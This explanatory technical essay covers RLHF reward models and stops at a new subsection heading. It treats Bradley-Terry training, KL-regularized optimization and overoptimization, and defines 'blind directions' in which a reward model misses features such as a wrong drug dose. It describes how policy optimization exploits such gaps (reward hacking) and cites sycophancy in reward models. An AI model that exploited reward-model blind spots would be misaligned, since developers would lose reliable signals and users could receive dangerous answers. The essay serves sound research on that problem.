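# Blind directions in reward models and how policy optimization exploits them

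## How reward models are trained and optimized against

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a single number meant to track how good the response is. Developers of language models use it in place of a human judge, because people could not grade every response that a training run generates. They first train the reward model on a sample of choices that people (or another AI model) made between responses. Then they train the language model to produce responses that score higher, using reinforcement learning, a method in which a system tries actions and shifts toward those that earned more reward. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the language model being trained is called the policy.

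A reward model can reward something worthless, such as sheer length. It can also miss something that matters. For example, it may give nearly the same score to two summaries of a medical report when one has the right dose and the other has the wrong dose. A *blind direction* of the reward model is a change in responses that matters to the people being served but barely changes the score. When training optimizes a score that doesn't reflect dose accuracy, the effect on that accuracy depends on how the score is produced and how the policy is trained to increase it.

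### Learning a score from comparisons

People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026), so reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, a response that someone preferred and a response that they rejected. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, describes a typical collection process. Contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models trained on some contractors' rankings predicted the others' choices with about 70% accuracy. The labels are therefore noisy, and the fit is far from perfect even before policy optimization starts.

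To turn choices into scores, developers mostly use a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The Bradley-Terry loss for one pair is $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $r_w$ is the score of the preferred response and $r_l$ the score of the other. Training adjusts the network to make the average loss small. If the preferred response scores 2.0 and the other 1.0, the gap is 1, the predicted probability of the observed choice is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be 1.31. Widening the correct gap from 1 to 3 reduces the loss to 0.05, after which the pair has little effect on training.

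Replacing the scores 2.0 and 1.0 with 102 and 101 would change nothing, because only the gap enters the formula. A raw score of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself. The InstructGPT team set a reference point by shifting its scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero. Since both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, the data also do not determine how scores on one prompt compare with scores on another.

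The network that computes the score is usually a converted language model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the standard design. A language model turns the text so far into a long vector of numbers, the hidden state, and its last layer uses this vector to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The developer replaces that last layer with the *reward head*, a linear layer with one output, which acts on the hidden state at the end of the response. The score is a weighted sum of the entries in that hidden state, $r(x,y)=\eta^\top \phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is the hidden state and $\eta$ the weights of the head. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, $\phi$ has 4,096 entries.

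Substituting that into the Bradley-Terry formula makes the gap $\eta^\top[\phi(x,y_w)-\phi(x,y_l)]$. If the rest of the network stays fixed, fitting the head is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two hidden states. But developers usually train the whole network on the same loss, so the comparisons shape the hidden state as well as the weights applied to it.

### Judges of other kinds

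A scalar reward model scores each response separately. A pairwise preference classifier compares two responses and picks one without scoring either. Its choices may not form a consistent ranking, since it can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Its choice can also depend on the order in which the responses are presented. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies on such classifiers, running every pair in both orders and discarding pairs for which the two orders produced different winners.

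A process reward model, used for mathematics and other long reasoning, scores each step of the argument. It is trained on steps labeled correct, neutral or incorrect. An outcome reward model is trained only on whether the final answer was right, so bad reasoning that reaches the right answer counts as a success.

A language-model judge is a general-purpose model given written grading instructions, and it needs no preference training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) study a judge that marks each item on a checklist as satisfied or not, and the reward is the weighted share of items satisfied. The checklist makes the standard explicit, but the reward is still a proxy for response quality. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a reward from an AI judge inherits the judge's blind spots in place of human ones.

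### What the policy maximizes

With a reward model in hand, the obvious goal would be the highest possible average score. Developers almost always add a brake. The usual objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

averaged over prompts. Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, the model from which reinforcement learning starts. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the policy produces things that the reference policy would rarely have produced. The weight $\beta$ sets the price of departure. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for this KL penalty: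 it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. To check it, substitute $\pi^*$ back in. The objective for a given prompt becomes $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy and the second is at its best, zero, exactly when $\pi=\pi^*$.

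The best policy therefore reweights the reference policy, multiplying the odds between any two responses by $\exp((r_1-r_2)/\beta)$. When $\beta$ is small, even a modest difference in reward changes the odds greatly. Suppose the reference policy gives a response once in a thousand tries, and that response scores one point above all the alternatives. Its share rises to about 0.3% at $\beta=1$ and to about 96% at $\beta=0.1$.

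Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly for a language model, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) avoids this by solving the formula for the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities. It then puts that expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. Other methods approach the optimum by sampling.

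The simplest of these is best-of-n selection, which draws $n$ responses from the reference policy, scores them all, and keeps the top one. It changes no weights but still shifts the distribution of answers. The divergence from the reference policy is usually given as $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is about 5.9 nats (the natural-log unit of divergence) for $n=1{,}000$ and only about 10 for $n=60{,}000$.

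PPO (proximal policy optimization) changes the policy's weights. It samples responses and makes each one more likely if its reward is higher than a second network predicted, or less likely if its reward is lower. A clipping rule limits how far one update can move the policy. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) drops the second network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and gives each an advantage equal to its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) calculates these advantages for groups of five, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. A correct answer gets an advantage of +1.79 if it is the only one in the group, but +0.45 if it is one of four. If all five answers score the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from their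 rewards. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a group whose scores differ by a hundredth of a point produces advantages as large as a group whose scores differ by ten points. GRPO will therefore push on very small differences in the learned score, whether or not they reflect differences in quality.

### Overoptimization

All these methods raise the learned score, but early evidence indicated that they improve quality only up to a point. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) compared policies trained with PPO at a range of KL penalties and had people judge the summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse. Eventually the reward model became anti-correlated with human preferences, so a higher score predicted a worse summary. Overoptimization is the stage at which the learned score still rises while true quality falls.

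Tracing that curve in detail with human judges would be very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the true quality of a response. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimized policies against the proxies, and tracked the gold score during optimization. Most later experiments on the subject use this setup.

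Gold scores rose and then fell. With distance defined as $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, two short formulas fit the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

with different constants $a$ and $b$ for each method. The first peaks at $d=a/2b$ and is back to zero at twice that distance. It also passed a fair test: Gao and colleagues settled on it with data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then checked it at $n=60{,}000$. In the reinforcement learning runs, larger proxies had a smaller $b$ and about the same $a$, so a bigger reward model bought a later and higher peak. A bigger policy didn't move the peak much, though they tried only two sizes. And a KL penalty acted like stopping early. It halted the policy sooner on the same curve and did not lift the curve, a result that they warned might depend on their training settings. (When a reward model's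 errors have heavy tails, the penalty can fail altogether.)

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the drop in true quality to the policy leaving the region where the reward model had learned anything reliable. They add that the proxy can also be described as failing to depend on relevant features, which means it is blind to them. Independent, normally distributed noise added to true quality couldn't cause the drop, because it makes selecting on the proxy less effective but not harmful. If noise and quality vary equally, for example, half of each point of apparent gain is real.

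The gold model is not a person, and the setup can't measure any gap between what labelers choose and what people need, as the paper concedes. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had raised the same worry about using one pool of human labelers for both training and evaluation. Good results show that the policy fits those labelers' judgments, but not whether the judgments capture what people care about.

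Later work has mostly confirmed the basic pattern in more settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and related algorithms, with GPT-4's judgments as the gold score. Yang and colleagues found the same rise and fall with a judge that grades by rubric. On medical questions, the score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 of training and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%.

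The role of data is clearer than it was in 2022, when Gao and colleagues could say only that more comparisons helped. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit on the true gain that grows as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the allowed KL divergence. Beyond a divergence of roughly $\log M$, the limit stops rising because the comparisons contain no further information to use. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons closely fit the predicted dependence on $M$, although a plain $\log M$ fit about as well for the smallest proxy. These experiments tested best-of-n and an idealized reweighting of samples, and did not train policies. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about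 40%.

In 2022, Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on held-out pairs would be equally robust to optimization, which would make a quick static test a good guide to robustness. Later work by Raychev and colleagues weighs against this. They compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that answer at once, on creative writing. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs at every size, but the answer-only judges trained the better policy in seven of eight matched settings, as rated by a gold evaluator. In one comparison, the policy trained on a reasoning judge peaked at a gold Elo rating (a score computed from pairwise contests) of 803 and fell to 501 by step 460, while the policy trained on the answer-only counterpart peaked at 961. These results call for some caution because the two kinds of judge also differed in how they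 were trained, the gold evaluator was itself an answer-only model, and a small follow-up with another judge was inconclusive. Still, accuracy on a fixed set of pairs clearly isn't enough to establish that a reward model will work well in training.

Not every flaw in a reward model makes true reward rise and then fall during optimization. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true reward under an imperfect proxy may also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. In the simplest case, a proxy overstates the reward of every response by the same amount. It still ranks the responses correctly, so selecting on it does no harm. An error does damage only if it differs between responses to the same prompt and optimization favors the responses on which it is large.

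## What it means for a reward model to be blind to a feature

A reward model that takes no account of whether a dose is right makes an error that differs between responses to the same prompt. It overrates the answer with the wrong dose by as much as the right dose is worth to the patient. To say exactly when this happens, let $J(x,y)$ be the judgment of the intended evaluator, the person or group whom the system is supposed to serve. A change from response $y$ to response $y'$ runs along a blind direction when

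$$|r(x,y')-r(x,y)|\le\tau \quad\text{while}\quad |J(x,y')-J(x,y)|\ge\delta,$$

where $\tau$ is small and $\delta$ is large enough to matter.

Whether a score gap is small depends on what it is compared with, since raw scores have no unit. One option is to convert the gap into a predicted preference. A gap of 0.1 gives the higher-scoring response a 52.5% chance of being preferred, which is close to a coin toss. For training with GRPO, it is better to compare the gap with the spread of scores among the policy's own responses to the prompt, since GRPO divides score differences by that spread.

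Suppose someone asks how much paracetamol a healthy adult can take in a day, and a pharmacist evaluates the answers. The scores in this table are invented.

| Case | First answer | Second answer | Pharmacist | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind direction | Up to 4 grams. | Up to 14 grams. | Second is dangerous | 2.0 and 2.0 |
| Correct invariance | Up to 4 grams. | No more than 4 grams. | Equally good | 2.0 and 2.0 |
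| Oversensitivity | Up to 4 grams. | Great question! Up to 4 grams. | Equally good | 2.0 and 3.1 |
| Undetermined direction | Up to 4 grams. | Up to 4 grams, or less if you drink heavily. | Second is better | 2.0 and 2.9 in one training run, 2.0 and 1.2 in another |

A blind direction and a correct invariance produce the same scores. Only the pharmacist can tell them apart, which limits what anyone can establish by inspecting the network alone. (A model that scored 14 grams above 4 grams would be plainly wrong, and wrong in a way that is easier to notice.)

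Whether a direction is undetermined depends on the training data. Any single model trained on that data still gives the remark about drinking some score, so the model will appear sensitive to the direction, or blind to it if the score happens to be near zero. Training again on the same data can produce a different result.

Teaching a reward model to respond to a feature requires different training pairs from teaching it to ignore one. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) separate causal attributes, which determine how good an answer is for a given query, from spurious ones, which only correlate with preferences in the data. To teach sensitivity, they have a language model improve or degrade one causal attribute of an answer, such as its factuality, and label the better version as preferred. To teach invariance, they attach two answers to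 an unrelated question and label the pair a tie. The loss on a tie, $-\tfrac12[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)]$, is smallest when the score gap $\Delta$ is 0.

### Text, hidden state and weights

People judge texts, so the definition applies to pairs of texts. Researchers often make the claim about hidden states instead, because the arithmetic is simple there. The score is $\eta^\top\phi$, so moving the hidden state $\phi$ by any vector $v$ with $\eta^\top v=0$ leaves the score unchanged. When the hidden state has 4,096 entries, these vectors form a 4,095-dimensional space. Even a random vector is nearly perpendicular to the head $\eta$, with a cosine typically about 0.016 in size (0 is perpendicular, 1 is parallel).

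A perpendicular direction is therefore interesting only if some edit to a real response moves the hidden state in that direction and the edit matters to the evaluator.

In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) measured the cosine for six concepts, including verbosity and hedging, in two 8-billion-parameter reward models. The cosines ran from about 0.25 to 0.34 in Skywork-Reward, far above chance, but none exceeded 0.08 in ArmoRM. However, ArmoRM has no single head vector because it combines 19 objectives with weights that depend on the prompt, so Nadaf used the average of the 19 objectives' vectors. A concept could be perpendicular to that average and still change the score a lot on particular prompts.

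The orthogonality argument also holds only at the very last step. Llama-type models rescale the hidden state to a standard size just before the head. A vector perpendicular to both the head and the state, and as long as the state, would therefore cut the score by about 30%. Further back the argument fails outright, since later layers can turn a perpendicular movement into one that changes the score. Nadaf compared each component's direct contribution to the score with the effect of swapping in its output from the competing response. On one helpfulness pair in Skywork-Reward, a block in the last layer contributed the most, 5.60 points, but swapping it did almost nothing. Swapping a block in the first layer, whose direct contribution was unremarkable, moved the score by 30.31. (Nadaf ran this test on only one pair per category.)

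Training data can leave a reward model's weights undetermined in some directions. With the hidden states fixed, let $d_i=\phi(x_i,y_w)-\phi(x_i,y_l)$ be the difference between the two states in training pair $i$. A direction $v$ is undetermined if $d_i^\top v=0$ for every $i$. The heads $\eta$ and $\eta+cv$ then produce the same gap on every training pair, and so the same loss, for any number $c$. If $c\neq 0$, they produce different gaps between new responses whose hidden states differ along $v$. A model with head $\eta$ is blind to $v$ if $\eta^\top v=0$, which the training data don't guarantee. Suppose the hidden state has two entries, fluency and correctness of the dose, and all training pairs differ only in fluency. The heads $(1,0)$, $(1,5)$ and $(1,-5)$ fit the data equally well, but only $(1,0)$ is blind to whether the dose is correct.

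In that example, the hidden state contains the dose perfectly. Researchers test for this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a feature from the hidden state. A linear probe is a weight vector, like the head. The probe $(0,1)$ recovers the dose, while the head $(1,0)$ gives it no weight.

Trained networks can keep information that their task doesn't need. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained sentence encoders to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense so that tense could not help. Probes still recovered tense with 78% to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of this came from the pretrained word vectors, since accuracy was only 60% to 63% when the encoders started from random ones. A reward model likewise starts from a pretrained language model, and the Bradley-Terry loss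 does little to remove information that the score doesn't need.

Yan, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, found a similar gap in the language model Qwen3.5-9B on logic questions with three possible answers. A probe on the model's hidden state identified the right answer 97% of the time. The model's own output layer, applied to the same hidden state, was right 57% of the time, and its scores for the complete answer strings were at chance. On a variant with different vocabulary, those string scores ranked "unknown" first on 999 of 1,000 questions. Adding a fixed constant to each label's score, chosen without looking at the right answers, raised accuracy from 33% to 60%. The scores therefore contained much of the information, but a general bias outweighed it. The same can presumably happen in a reward model if a correct dose adds a little to the score and ordinary differences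 in style add far more. The dose then rarely decides which response scores higher, even though it slightly affects the score.

### Invariance-based adversarial examples

The idea of harmful insensitivity was worked out for image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input that someone constructs to make a model err. Most research had concerned tiny changes that flip a classifier's answer although a person sees the same object. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, added the reverse case. With $D(x)$ for the classifier's label and $o(x)$ for the label an oracle, such as a person, would give, the two kinds are:

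- *Perturbation-based:* $D(x^*)\ne D(x)$ although $o(x^*)=o(x)$.
- *Invariance-based:* $G(x^*)=G(x)$ although $o(x^*)\ne o(x)$, where $G$ is a hidden layer, the full set of class scores or the label alone.

The choice of $G$ matters because images with the same hidden state must get the same class scores, and images with the same class scores must get the same label, but the converses don't always hold. For a reward model, the counterpart of a set of images with the same class scores is a level set, which contains all the responses to a prompt that get the same score.

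Jacobsen and colleagues built an image classifier that can be run in reverse, to see how much a classifier could miss. It turns an image's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers, of which only 1,000, one per category, determine the label. They combined those 1,000 numbers from one image with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backward. The resulting picture looks like the second image but gets exactly the same class scores as the first. The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, compared with 30.4% for the standard ResNet18, and an approximate version of the attack worked on an ordinary ResNet152. They attribute the problem to the usual training loss, which does not reward a network for using more evidence once a few features predict the label well.

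*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) uses a toy problem that clarifies how the two failures are related. Points lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, and a classifier must label each point by its sphere. The classifier computes distance from the center but ignores ten of the coordinates, and it is nearly perfect on test data. Yet an attacker can move a point along the outer sphere, putting more of its length into the ten ignored coordinates, until the classifier labels it as inner. This is a perturbation-based failure because the label changes while the point stays on the outer sphere. Moving a point from the inner sphere to that same final position produces an invariance-based failure, because the true class changes but the label does not. The same misclassified point therefore fits both definitions,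 depending on which point it is compared with. Blindness is likewise a property of pairs of responses, so it can't be found by examining one response alone.

### How training against oversensitivity can cause blindness

A classifier that always gives the same answer is unaffected by perturbations because it is blind to every feature. This is an extreme case. For linear maps in general, oversensitivity and blindness can vary independently, but Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) argue in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that the usual defenses reduce oversensitivity by increasing blindness.

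Those defenses train a classifier to keep its label for every image within some distance $\varepsilon$ of a training image. Let $x_2$ be the closest image that shows something else, and let $\varepsilon^*$ be its distance from the training image. Simple pixel distances match human perception poorly, so there will be an image $x_1$ that still shows the original object but lies farther away than $x_2$. With $\varepsilon$ below $\varepsilon^*$, the classifier may still get $x_1$ wrong. A radius large enough to include $x_1$ also includes $x_2$, so the classifier learns to give $x_2$ the original label. A distance without this defect would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier, because it could be used to label each image correctly by its nearest labeled neighbor.

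Tramèr and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, altering images until people read a different digit. When the alteration changed few pixels, an undefended network agreed with people on 80% of the altered images, while the robust networks agreed on 27% to 58%. One network had a proof of 87% accuracy under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. It matched people's labels on 63% of 100 altered images within that limit, and on 12% of 50 images that a researcher had altered by hand. The proof is correct, but it measures accuracy against the original label even when people no longer see that digit. Tramèr and colleagues also cite a result showing the opposite effect on internal representations, where robust models make it harder to find different-looking images with nearly the same representation.

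The trade-off also appears in text. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) trained the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, while randomly swapping in synonyms. The success rate of synonym attacks fell from 36% to 11%, but that of antonym attacks rose from 56% to 63%. In a related task, a BERT model still classed two questions as duplicates after "difference" was changed to "sameness" in one of them.

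Other results from the same experiments make the trade-off look less fundamental. A different robust training method cut synonym attacks to 22% and barely changed antonym attacks. Training on both kinds of swap cut synonym attacks to about 26% and antonym attacks to about 34%, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. The damage seems to come from teaching invariance with a crude measure of similarity and nothing to counterbalance it.

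The evidence for this trade-off is thinner in reward models. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, reweighted training pairs to make a 9-billion-parameter reward model less responsive to style. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on questions where style favors the wrong answer, and overall accuracy held steady, but accuracy fell on a safety subset. They traced the fall to a small class of training pairs, so it may reflect those particular data more than the trade-off. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that several recent reward models, trained on data curated to stop them from favoring long answers, are still too sensitive to length but now penalize it, sometimes enough to rank a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

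The danger is easiest to see in edits to the reward head. *HARVE* (2026) estimates the direction in which hidden states move from good responses to ones that exploit the reward model, and makes the head less sensitive to it. An edit that removed all sensitivity would deliberately make the head blind to that direction. This does no harm as long as no feature that matters moves hidden states in the same direction.

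### Features that matter only sometimes, or only to some people

A claim that a reward model is blind to a feature has to specify which prompts it covers, because the same feature can improve one response and worsen another. A warning about drug interactions, for example, improves an answer about paracetamol but doesn't belong in a birthday poem. Averaging over prompts can make a model seem blind when it isn't, or hide blindness on some prompts. If a reward model adds a point for the warning on half the prompts and subtracts one on the other half, its average response is zero even though it responds to the warning on every prompt. A model that rewards correct numbers on 98% of prompts still rewards them on average, even if they have no effect on its score for the 2% of prompts that concern doses.

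A reward model can treat a feature differently on different prompts only if its score depends on the prompt, and that dependence can be weak. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) found that best-of-n selection on math problems worked almost as well when the reward model was given a truncated question instead of the full one.

Some features matter only in combination. Hedging is good in a wrong answer and bad in a right one. Fein and colleagues write the ideal order as $r(C)\ge r(C{+}U)\ge r(I{+}U)\ge r(I)$, where $C$ is a correct answer, $I$ an incorrect one and $U$ an added expression of uncertainty. All five reward models they tested tended to score direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones, and accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer contained a hedge. These models plainly respond to hedging. The possible blindness is to whether the hedge fits,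 and measuring it takes all four versions of an answer:

$$\big[r(I{+}U)-r(I)\big]-\big[r(C{+}U)-r(C)\big].$$

A hedge can change the score a lot, yet by nearly the same amount in right and wrong answers. With a linear head that sees only one entry for "hedged" and another for "correct", the change is always exactly the same, whatever the weights. The head needs a third entry for the combination to score hedges differently in right and wrong answers. Theory gives little help with this case. Jacobsen and colleagues prove that a modified loss can remove excessive invariance, but their proof assumes that the features a classifier uses are never informative only in combination with those it doesn't use.

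People also disagree about some features. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that annotators' preferences diverged in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in another, mostly because of taste or ambiguous prompts rather than annotator error. If annotators split evenly over a feature, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives it a gap of zero. The score is then right for the average annotator, but blind to a feature that matters to each individual one. In practice, reward models often give a sizable gap even when annotators disagree. A model that Zhang and colleagues trained on majority labels gave an average gap of 1.57 points where annotators agreed and 1.22 where they diverged.

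Uneven splits raise a harder problem, because the learned reward doesn't reflect how much the minority has at stake. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from well-off families. Those users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, but a minority badly needs to. The paper proves that, with enough comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, standard preference learning ranks responses by Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the others. If there are only two responses and 80% of users prefer the one that omits the grant, its learned reward is higher by $\log(0.8/0.2)\approx1.4$. The gap would be the same whether the other 20% stood to lose a minor convenience or their chance of a degree.

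So the score depends on whether grant information is present, but not on how much that information is worth to those who need it. This response has the right sign if $J$ measures the majority vote, but may well have the wrong sign if $J$ measures total benefit. The definition of a blind direction doesn't specify which one $J$ should measure, so whoever applies it has to choose.

### What the word "direction" assumes

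A "direction" in texts is just a kind of change. Applied to hidden states, the term also implies that adding the feature moves $\phi$ by roughly the same vector $v$ in every response, so one number, $\eta^\top v$, describes the effect in all of them.

Nadaf added increasing amounts of a concept's vector to the hidden state of Skywork-Reward and found that the score changed linearly. For all six concepts, the slope was about 2.9 times the cosine between the vector and the head, which is what the head's own arithmetic would produce. The linear result may therefore be weak evidence that real edits for a concept such as agreement all move the hidden state the same way.

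The assumption can fail even in simple cases. Suppose the score peaks at 200 words and falls on either side. Near the peak, a few extra words barely change the score, so a test with small edits would find blindness to length, although another thousand words would lower the score a lot. Factual accuracy probably fits the assumption even less well. A wrong dose and an invented court ruling have little in common besides being false, so there may be no shared vector for a head to weigh. A reward model could detect one kind of error and miss the other, and an average "accuracy direction" would describe neither. Fein and colleagues found that removing linear directions reduced biases involving length, hedging and answer position, but that sycophancy (siding with the user regardless of the facts) and sensitivity to particular models' writing styles persisted.

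Real edits also rarely change only one feature. Srivastava and colleagues point out that rewriting an answer to make it clearer can change its length too. If a correction gains half a point for accuracy and loses half a point for added length, the score stays the same, and the reward model looks blind to accuracy when it isn't. To rule this out, a researcher has to vary length separately or compare many corrections that lengthen the answer by different amounts.

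## Why some features leave no trace in a reward model

In the example with fluency and dose, no training pair varied the dose. In real preference data, a few pairs usually differ in the dose, or many differ in it slightly, so training can estimate its weight, but poorly. A short calculation shows how poor the estimate is, assuming that the reward is linear in the hidden state, the hidden state stays fixed, and people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model.

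### Too few comparisons that vary the feature

As before, let $d_i$ be the difference between the hidden states of the two responses in pair $i$, and let $p_i$ be the model's probability for the observed choice. Fisher information measures how tightly data pin down a parameter. Liu and colleagues give the contribution of one comparison as

$$p_i(1-p_i)\,d_i d_i^\top.$$

Whatever the two responses have in common cancels out of $d_i$, so the comparison contains no information about it. The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair and only 0.045 when the scores differ by 3 points, so lopsided pairs teach less. If all $n$ pairs are nearly even, the total information is $n\Sigma/4$, where

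$$\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n d_i d_i^\top$$

is the covariance matrix of the feature differences, taken around zero. For a direction $v$ of length 1, $v^\top\Sigma v$ is the average squared difference along $v$. The eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ are perpendicular directions whose weights can be estimated independently, and each eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the average squared difference along its eigenvector.

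In large samples, the estimated head scatters around the true one with a covariance equal to the inverse of the information, $4\Sigma^{-1}/n$. The standard error along an eigenvector is therefore

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{n\lambda}}.$$

With 10,000 near-even comparisons, the standard error of the estimated weight is 0.02 in a direction whose eigenvalue is 1, but it is 2 in a direction whose eigenvalue is 0.0001. If the true weight is 0.5 in both directions, the first estimate will be close, while the second will have the wrong sign about 40% of the time. Reducing the second estimate's standard error to 0.02 would take 100 million comparisons.

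An eigenvalue of 0.0001 can mean that every pair differs by 0.01 along the direction, or that one pair in 10,000 differs by 1 and the rest don't differ at all. In the second case, the dataset has only one comparison that is informative about the direction, and the large-sample formula is too optimistic.

Features that vary a lot can cause the same problem if they vary together. Suppose the more accurate answer in a pair is almost always longer, and the differences in accuracy and length each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9999. The direction that raises accuracy while lowering length then has an eigenvalue of 0.0001. The data give a precise estimate of the sum of the two weights, but the accuracy weight alone has a standard error of 1.4. Even thousands of pairs that differ in accuracy may therefore not show whether people were choosing accuracy or length.

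*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) notes that the covariance matrix has one eigenvector for each entry of the hidden state. If there are fewer independent differences than entries, some eigenvalues are exactly zero. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs but at most eight independent differences, because the rest are combinations of those eight.

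A badly estimated weight does little damage as long as responses hardly vary along its direction. If two new responses differ by 0.01 along that direction, an error of 2 in the weight shifts their score gap by 0.02. If optimization produces responses that differ by 1, the same error shifts the gap by 2. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) proves a worst-case bound for linear rewards that reflects this. The bound on the policy's shortfall from the best achievable true reward includes a term proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}+c}$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue and $c$ is a small regularization constant. If $c$ is negligible, a drop in the smallest eigenvalue from 1 to 0.0001 makes that term 100 times as large. A policy that never moves along the weak direction would do much better than the bound.

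A dataset with too few samples can miss a rare feature altogether. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, simulated this with 20 perpendicular directions, one of which appeared with a small probability $q$. They drew $n$ samples, checked whether every direction had appeared, and repeated this 10,000 times for each setting. The chance of missing the rare direction is $(1-q)^n$, so for $q=0.001$ it is 37% with 1,000 samples and 0.7% with 5,000.

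In their analysis, one appearance of the feature is enough because they assume access to the true reward of each response. Preference labels are much weaker evidence. If a fraction $q$ of pairs differ by one unit in the rare feature and the rest don't differ in it, then $\lambda=q$ and the standard error is $2/\sqrt{nq}$. At $q=0.001$, only about five of 5,000 comparisons vary the feature, so the standard error is about 0.9.

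Li and colleagues also prove that the trained policy's shortfall can shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, regardless of the number of dimensions, even when the data can't identify all the weights. But they assume that, for every prompt and response, the part of the feature vector outside the directions seen in training shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$. A feature that is rare but large breaks this assumption. In their simulation, the rare direction lies wholly outside the seen ones until it first appears.

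### What training does with a weight the data do not settle

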